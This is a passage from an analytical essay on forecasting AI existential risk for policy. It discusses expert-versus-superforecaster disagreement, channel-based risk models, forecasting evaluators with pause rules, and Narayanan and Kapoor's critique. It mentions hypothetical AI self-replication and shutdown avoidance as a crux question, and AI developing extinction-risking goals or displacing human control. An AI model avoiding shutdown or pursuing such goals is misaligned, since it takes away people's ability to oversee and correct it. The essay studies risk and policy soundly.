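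The two groups hardly converged. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's case well. The result isn't very unusual either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, only about 34 percent reported a clear change of belief.

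The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and change each group's estimate as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would close an expected 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5 percent of it.

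A question can do much more than this only if the two sides already disagree about its answer. Suppose a concerned expert gives an event a 60 percent chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't, for an overall estimate of 20 percent. A sceptic gives the event a 10 percent chance, and puts the risk at 1 percent if it happens and 0.02 percent if it doesn't. The gap between their overall estimates starts at about 20 points, and it grows to 29 if the event happens or shrinks to 5 if it doesn't. If the event's true chance is 35 percent, halfway between their forecasts, the gap falls to 13 points on average. But if they had agreed on the event's chance and been right, the average gap afterwards would be the same as before.

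The study was more successful at ruling out explanations for the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' estimate of the risk once it exists is about 0.13 percent and the concerned group's is about 23 percent. So disagreement about whether such AI will arrive this century explains almost none of the gap. The groups differed over when AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

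Two such groups could probably agree on much of what a licence would do to each channel. Most of their dispute would then be about the baseline hazards and the exponents. They would still disagree, but they wouldn't need to argue about how many developers will leave the market. A legislator choosing between their recommendations would benefit too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments that supporters and critics of AI made on a popular podcast, likewise attributes the dispute more to different causal models and forecasts than to different values. The analysis is meant to help bystanders understand the debate, which doesn't require the opponents to change their minds.

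Even if the groups agreed on every input, the sceptics might still reject the total, because they tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and a risk model is such an argument.

A single probability can also hide what people disagree about. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts to divide their judgement into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, with the three shares adding up to one. The probability of a catastrophe is the share for it divided by the sum of the shares for and against. A sceptic with shares of 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1 percent, while a concerned expert with shares of 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 gives it 25 percent. They agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

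Nobody asked the participants in *Roots of Disagreement* for these shares, so the example shows only what is possible. Lohn admits that different rules for combining experts' shares can give strange and varied results. But an analyst could ask for the shares without combining them, and would at least learn whether an expert's exponent of −0.4 rests on evidence or is a guess.

### Changing one input

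Suppose the four-channel policy from the worked example becomes law, and a year later the fourth frontier developer, which experts had expected to leave, is still in business. An analyst with only the experts' holistic estimates would have to ask each expert for a new estimate. With the model, she can change the number of developers from three to four, which raises the estimated risk under the policy from 16.0 to 17.1 percent.

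This revision is incomplete. The experts had expected safety investment to rise by half, partly because the three remaining developers would be under less pressure. If the fourth stays, investment might rise by only 30 percent, which would make the risk 17.8 percent. The analyst will make this second correction only if somebody wrote down that the investment estimate depended on the number of developers.

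### Scoring forecasts that resolve early

Forecasts of release dates and spending can be scored against what happens, unlike a probability of human extinction. Abaluck's proposal for AI evaluators with inside access to laboratories relies on forecasts that can be scored. If the forecast probability of a disaster passed a set level, the regulator would pause further development and human auditors would investigate. Development would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period.

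For this to work, each question has to be as precise as a prediction market contract. Abaluck's example supposes that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without certain biosecurity safeguards. The question is whether an incident somewhere in the world will kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial contributing cause.

Before any regulator relies on such forecasts, Abaluck wants to test the evaluators on events that happen more often. They would first forecast release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and changes in company valuations, to see whether inside information lets them beat public forecasts. They would then forecast possible precursors of a catastrophe, such as biosecurity failures short of a disaster and how much one AI model can speed up the training of others. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview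 made the training of a small neural network about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. The evaluators could try to predict how later models would do on harder versions of that task. In both stages, Abaluck would compare their forecasts with those of superforecasters and prediction markets.

The evaluators would already be decent forecasters. Abaluck finds the best language models about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of recent results, puts them above the public but behind professional forecasters. The AI models had no inside information in either comparison.

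However, an evaluator could predict every release date correctly and still be wrong about whether a release will lead to a catastrophe. Inside access helps with predicting dates because they are in the laboratory's plans, but no laboratory has a record of how much doubling safety research reduces the hazard. Good scores on release dates and spending therefore support the channel estimates but don't test the exponents. The precursors are more closely related to catastrophe, but someone still has to judge how often they lead to one.

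The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either high or low estimates.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred, compared with the experts' 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did, while the experts gave 8.6 percent. This is a fair reason to trust the experts more on the pace of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to trust their view of what fast progress would lead to. Across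 all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The pause rule also makes forecasts harder to score. If a high forecast stops a deployment, nobody learns what the deployment would have done. Most of the disaster forecasts that could be tested would therefore be those low enough for the regulator to let the laboratory continue.

### What a decision depends on

Legislators mainly need to know which disputes they must settle before voting on a policy. With the other inputs of the worked example fixed, the four-channel policy lowers the risk as long as the exponent on development time is below about 1.4, and the most pessimistic value considered so far was 1. A legislator choosing between that policy and doing nothing can therefore leave the argument about delay unsettled. If the alternative is the spending law, the legislator has to settle whether the exponent is above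 or below −0.5, because that determines which of the two leaves less risk.

This kind of statement is often more useful to a legislator than the estimate of 16.0 percent. It also gives opponents something specific to dispute, namely the other inputs that the 1.4 depends on.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. They say a state that limits people's freedom must justify doing so to them, and shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly, as they would if a government restricted open-weight models. A probability alone isn't a justification, so forecasters must be able to explain how they arrived at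 theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible bases for estimating the probability of extinction caused by AI. One is past frequencies, which insurers use because they have records of accidents involving similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases, and they think the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

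A well-supported theory could replace past cases. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, then use physics to work out how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and politics, and no comparable theory covers them.

Without records or a theory, people can rely only on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave an estimate at least 100 times lower.

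Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure skill at predicting very rare events, so a good track record can't justify trusting one forecaster over another on them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the better one was reliably ahead. They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and averaging a panel's answers won't remove a bias its members share.

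The hundred million figure overstates the difficulty because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference on the rare ones. If both answer the same questions, their scores on the ordinary ones cancel out and about 110,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,100 would be enough, which is a lot but not impossible. The more serious problem, which they also raise, is that skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

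Estimating by channel answers part of the objection, because some inputs can have the kinds of support that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. UK AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and a randomised trial has measured how often novices complete laboratory tasks. Economists can compare an AI licence with licences in other industries. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a record, but they warn about how people define the milestones. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of parity between human and machine intelligence before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which Narayanan and Kapoor think has little relevance to policy.

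None of this evidence supports the link from the channels to a catastrophe. That link has no past cases, accepted theory or track record behind it, so the objection applies to it in full. An official could publicly defend the claim that a rule would keep a dangerous model from being freely available for seven months, but she couldn't do the same for the claim that this lowers the risk of catastrophe by a particular number of points.

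How much this matters depends on the decision. If two bills cost the same, a legislator can compare their proportional effects on the hazard without settling how large the hazard is, though she still needs the exponents. To decide whether a costly bill is worth passing at all, she also needs the baseline hazard, the number Narayanan and Kapoor trust least.

The essay recommends policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that a policy should also help if the risk is high. The essay also asserts with confidence that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the same reader questioned the basis for that confidence when forecasts of the risk are so unreliable. The assertion is itself an estimate of a policy's effect on catastrophic risk, so it needs the same kind of justification as any other.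 Defending it would require explaining which channels the restrictions would make worse and by how much.

### Precise numbers and preferred answers

Publishing a model can also make a guess look like a measurement. Readers may take 16.0 percent as a finding although every number used to calculate it is invented. People also disagree about what such a figure means. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. They would use "optimist" only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

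The more inputs a model has, the easier it is to adjust towards a preferred answer. A supporter of the four-channel policy could choose exponents of −1 for development time, 0.5 for the number of developers and −0.6 for safety investment. The estimated reduction in risk would then be 8.7 points instead of 6.1. An opponent could choose 0, 0.1 and −0.2, which would reduce the estimate to 2.8 points. No evidence rules out any of these six values. The supporter's estimate is about three times the opponent's, although they agree about everything the policy does to the channels.

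An analyst can make this harder by fixing the exponents before anyone calculates a bill's effect, and by using the same ones for every later bill. A supporter who chose −1 for development time to help the four-channel policy would then have to accept −1 for later bills that cause delay, including ones he opposes. Holistic estimates have no equivalent check, since an expert can weigh delay differently each time without anyone noticing. But fixing the exponents early doesn't make them right, and a modeller who knows which kinds of bill are likely can still choose exponents that favour some of them.

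### Records, independent checks and updates

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed several safeguards for risk models, including a record of every assumption, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. When something changes, whoever maintains the model can use the record to find the inputs it affects. In the example of the developer that stayed, the record would include the link between the number of developers and safety investment.

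Outsiders can test parts of a model even when they can't test the whole. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's estimates with the results of controlled trials before adding those results to the model. The laboratory trial of novices allows this comparison for one factor in misuse. The forecasting panel greatly overestimated that factor, which is a reason to doubt its other answers too.

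Whoever checks a model should also be independent of its developer. Workshop participants thought that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers, who have the information, to build the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to challenge the results using their own information. Developers have an interest in a low estimate, so the evaluators would need the power to change inputs as well as comment on them.

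Publishing a misuse model in full could be dangerous, because a detailed model of an attack shows which steps are hardest and what would make them easier. The participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers. Tiered disclosure makes the model less open. Most readers could see that it includes DNA screening, but they couldn't check the estimate of how many attempts screening stops.

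Developers may also hide a danger they have found if reporting it exposes them to lawsuits. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for people who report in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. They also considered an assessment body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to compare models from independent groups. But that panel works by consensus, which has left it open to political pressure, and an AI version would face governments and companies with strong reasons to prefer low estimates.

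Someone also has to keep the risk model up to date. Most participants thought the maintainers should revise it in response to events, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a recorded assumption, rather than just on a fixed schedule. At the current pace of AI development this could mean several revisions a year, and participants worried that the groups who build risk models and test AI systems already have too few resources to keep up.
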